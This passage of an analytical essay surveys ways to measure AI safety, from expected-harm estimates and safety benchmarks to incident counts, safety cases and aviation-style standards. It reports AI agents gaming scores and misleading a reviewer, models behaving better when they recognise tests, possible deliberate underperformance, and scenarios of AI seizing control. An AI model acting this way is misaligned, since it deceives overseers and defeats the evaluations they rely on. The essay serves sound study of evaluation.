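Success in a simulated attack doesn't show how much damage a model would cause. Anterola and colleagues therefore translate capabilities into expected harm. For each type of attack, they calculate

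$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ is the damage from each success. They do this once with AI and once without, and add up the differences across all types of attack.

An invented example with one type of attack shows how sensitive the result is.

| Case | Attempts a year | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected harm a year | Added by AI |
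|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million | |
| With AI, higher success rate | 1,500 | 3% | $1 million | $45 million | $25 million |
| With AI, lower success rate | 1,500 | 2.1% | $1 million | $31.5 million | $11.5 million |

If a regulator allowed a model to add at most $20 million a year, this model would fail at a success rate of 3% and pass at 2.1%. A tester would need about 2,200 attempts to have an 80% chance of telling those two rates apart. Even then, a simulated network might be easier or harder to attack than real ones.

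The result also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers. If checks on customers reduce the factor to 0.1, the $25 million in the example falls to $2.5 million. The factor can exceed 1 when a company lets people download the model, because they can then remove its safeguards.

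Using this method, they estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime if anyone could use it. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of a catastrophic risk. To stay below that figure, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. The $68 billion depends on their own guesses about attackers and on an estimate that cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year, which could plausibly be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They find that public access would add more than $1 billion a year anywhere in that range. But California's figure is for a single incident, whereas almost three-quarters of the $68 billion comes from many smaller crimes such as phishing. The estimate also leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders.

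Expected harm is closer to what people care about than a test score is. Its drawback as a success measure is that nobody can observe how much crime there would have been without AI. An auditor could check the parts of the calculation, such as how often banned customers get back in, but the total would remain an estimate.

Anterola and colleagues decided that there was too little evidence to give a number for biological weapons. Companies and police have records of many thousands of cyberattacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have no success rate to start from and cannot check their estimates against events. A biological attack also requires several difficult steps, some of them physical. If planning has a 50% chance of success and the remaining steps together have a 1 in 10,000 chance, a model that made planning certain to succeed would double the overall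 chance, but only from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. To know whether such a model was dangerous, an evaluator would need to know how much it helped with the other steps, which current tests hardly cover.

Anthropic has measured this kind of help in trials with experts. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. Evaluators judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no margins of error, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

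### Safety benchmarks that measured capability

Researchers also score how models behave. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so a target score would be easy to set, and anyone with access to the model could check the result. But the score could improve for reasons unrelated to safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happened. They combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean that the models ranked in the same order on capability and on the safety benchmark, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to score lower on safety.

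| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

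The capability benchmarks correlated at about 68% with one another on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. Scores on both also rose with training compute. A developer could therefore build a larger model and present its higher ETHICS score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They suggest that tests of a model's knowledge of ethics tend to track capability, while tests of its behavior may not.

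These correlations describe models from 2024 or earlier. The models ranged from tiny ones to some of the best open ones of the time, and such a wide range tends to strengthen correlations. A high correlation means that a better score is poor evidence that safety research has worked, but the property measured can still be valuable, since a model that avoids misconceptions is more useful than one that repeats them. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

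Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) later found other problems in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents, models that take actions with software tools. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. The usual R-Judge score gives no direct credit for recognizing a safe record. The same program would get 0.5, no better than guessing, if the score counted safe and unsafe records equally.

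The benchmarks also ranked the models differently. Of 18 models, the small Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but the worst at recognizing safe records on R-Judge. A model that attempts a harmful task and fails can score well on AgentHarm, so a model can appear safe because it is incompetent. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and call their analysis exploratory, but the "unsafe" program's score follows from the scoring rule and doesn't depend on which models they chose.

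### Fixing ten known failures

If researchers agreed on a list of failures and a good test for each, they could set a target for reducing them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried something close to this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy, leaking private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

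Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared their results. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed. A method that raised a model's score from 60% to 90% would close three-quarters of the gap. The researchers combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so large gains on one benchmark couldn't make up for a lack of progress on another. They also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

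Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

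In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agents were trying to improve their score on the same automated audit that produced the final result. The main experiment's results are more convincing because the researchers kept that audit separate as a final check.

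The agents sometimes gamed the scores. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. In others, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating, but the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8 and may have missed tricks that a different model or a person would have noticed.

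The study is good evidence that a clear measure can speed up work on known failures, at least in small models. It can't show that a model is safe, because the agents could only work on failures that had a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues mention that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. They also didn't check whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks. The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of the version on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that qualification.

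### How many clean tests are enough

A rare failure can escape a test even when the test covers it, just as polio can spread through a village without paralysing anyone. The same formula applies: if a model fails at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

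$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rates that the result rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | Above 1 in a million |

A developer who wanted to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses would therefore need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial failed, the total needed would rise to about 4.7 million. Three million trials would cost $3,000 if each were a short question costing a tenth of a cent, or $60 million if each were a long agent task costing $20. A failure rate of one in a million can still be too high, since a model that handled 100 million requests a day would average 100 failures a day.

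The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three million versions of the same question would not be independent, and an attacker will look for questions the tester left out. Chen and colleagues suggest research into estimating the chance of rare failures without waiting to observe them. Such methods could greatly reduce the number of trials, but they would depend on assumptions about how rare failures relate to common ones.

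### When a model recognizes the test

More trials don't help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains this problem in the Cold Takes post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He wishes AI safety research were like car safety research, where engineers can crash a test car and learn roughly what would happen in a real accident. If they miss a fault, the usual result is a few accidents and a recall.

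Suppose instead that researchers change how they train an AI system and then catch it in fewer deceptions. Karnofsky points out that the system may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean for years because he hid his doping well. An AI system that behaves well while people are in charge might also act differently once it could take control from them, and nobody can safely test this by giving it the chance.

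Karnofsky compares testing AI systems with testing Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company programmed to turn on their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this because they could test the cars on the road and understand the device used to cheat. Developers can similarly monitor AI systems in ordinary use, but that tells them little about what a system would do with an opportunity it has never had. Karnofsky also notes that today's systems may be too weak to show the behaviour that will matter later, and that nobody has experience with systems far more capable than people.

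Researchers have since found evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on an attempt to reduce covert actions such as lying about a task or secretly breaking a rule. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles that forbid such behaviour. In 26 sets of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

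But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers edited this reasoning to make them more aware of being tested, and more when the researchers removed that awareness. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests.

If, for example, a model took covert actions in 5% of real tasks but recognized 80% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, testers would measure a rate of 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong number. Tests of dangerous capabilities can also make a model look safer than it is, since the model might do worse on purpose. Anterola and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for Opus 4.6's lower score in the biological trials.

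### Counting incidents

Counting incidents in real use avoids this problem because the incidents are not tests. The count is also closer to an outcome measure than anything a developer can record before release. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful events, since even perfectly designed safety rules can't prevent all of them. A government could set a target such as halving the number of serious incidents per billion uses by a given year.

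The count would depend heavily on who looks for incidents. Stanford University's AI Index listed 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before, from a database that relies largely on news reports. More people were using AI, and more journalists were writing about it, so the increase doesn't show that AI systems had become more dangerous. If incidents double while use grows fourfold, the rate of incidents per use halves. Better reporting can raise the count, as it did for smallpox in India. Officials would also have to decide what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents could be recorded as a single incident or as hundreds.

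Incident counts are least useful for the worst risks. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 26%, and only if AI systems stayed the same throughout. Aviation partly solves this problem by studying near misses. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes, usually without being penalized. An AI version could collect cases in which a safeguard stopped an agent at the last moment. The number of reports should not be a target, because companies could meet it by reporting less.

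### Safety cases

Engineers in some dangerous industries have to write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case can combine many kinds of evidence, which makes it attractive for AI. A developer might argue that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon because it lacks some of the necessary knowledge, its filters block most requests, and staff would notice repeated attempts. An independent reviewer would then look for gaps in the argument.

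Anthropic's policy already contains a version of this. For biological and chemical weapons, it no longer specifies in advance which test results would cross a threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, the standard is instead "a compelling argument" that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. The proof of sufficient safeguards that OpenAI's leaders called for in November 2026 could take the same form.

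A safety case breaks the question "is it safe?" into smaller questions that people can check, but it doesn't provide certainty. If an argument needs five independent claims to be true and reviewers are 95% sure of each, they should be only 77% sure of the conclusion. Success would mean a reviewer accepts the argument, so much depends on who the reviewer is. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

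### Could a composite standard work as it does in aviation?

Aviation shows how much a standard can achieve without a direct test of the final number. Regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They worked backward from accident records. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them were due to faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the risk among them:

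$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

By the 3/n rule, a direct test would take three billion flight hours, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers instead test the parts, calculate how they could fail together, and make sure no single failure can cause a crash. Regulators then review the analysis, and independent investigators study accidents.

An AI standard could copy this method. Governments would decide how much harm is tolerable, divide it among the known ways that a system could cause it, and set a limit for each. Developers could combine safeguards. If two safeguards fail independently, and each fails at most once in 1,000 attempts, both will fail at most once in a million. Testing each one would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, instead of the three million needed to test the combination directly. Outside evaluators would run the tests, and incident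 reports would show where the analysis was wrong. The standard would have to require a pass on every part, because an average lets a developer offset a serious weakness with strength elsewhere.

The designers of an average can also change which model ranks as safer by changing the weights. In Wang and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.89 on AgentHarm and 0.32 on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent resists instructions planted by an attacker. Mistral-Large scored 0.24 and 0.81. With equal weights, Llama ranks as safer, by 0.61 to 0.53. If InjecAgent counts for three-quarters of the total, Mistral ranks as safer, by 0.67 to 0.46.

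*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) raises a deeper objection to relying on any number. It argues that a formal objective always differs somewhat from what its designers want, and that training produces a model that only approximates the objective. These differences may not matter when optimization is weak, but when it is strong, further improvement in the measure can make the real result worse, and nobody can work out in advance when that will start to happen. The paper concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit how far they optimize it.

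Their argument is about training, and they describe the most harmful outcome as a plausible default, not a proven result for real systems. England's waiting-time targets suggest that an imperfect measure can do more good than harm. But hospital managers could try only a few ways of meeting a target, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents tried about 150 for each failure in two days. If companies use such agents to pass a safety standard, any gap between the standard and real safety will matter much more.

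AI also lacks some of the conditions that make aviation's numbers credible. Engineers have decades of data on how often aircraft parts fail, and those parts can't detect that they are being tested, as an AI model might. Two AI safeguards built from the same model may share a weakness, so their failures may not be independent. Even in aviation, regulators require a strict development process for software instead of assigning it a failure rate, because they have no reliable way to measure one.

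Even in aviation, the method depends on identifying the dangerous failures correctly. Boeing allowed a control system on the 737 MAX to rely on a single sensor because it had not classed a malfunction of that system as catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would correct such a malfunction within seconds. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

A composite standard is therefore most promising for failures such as jailbreaks and leaks of private information, which happen often enough for regulators to identify bad tests from incident reports. Regulators would have no accident record to use in this way for an attempt by AI systems to take control from people.
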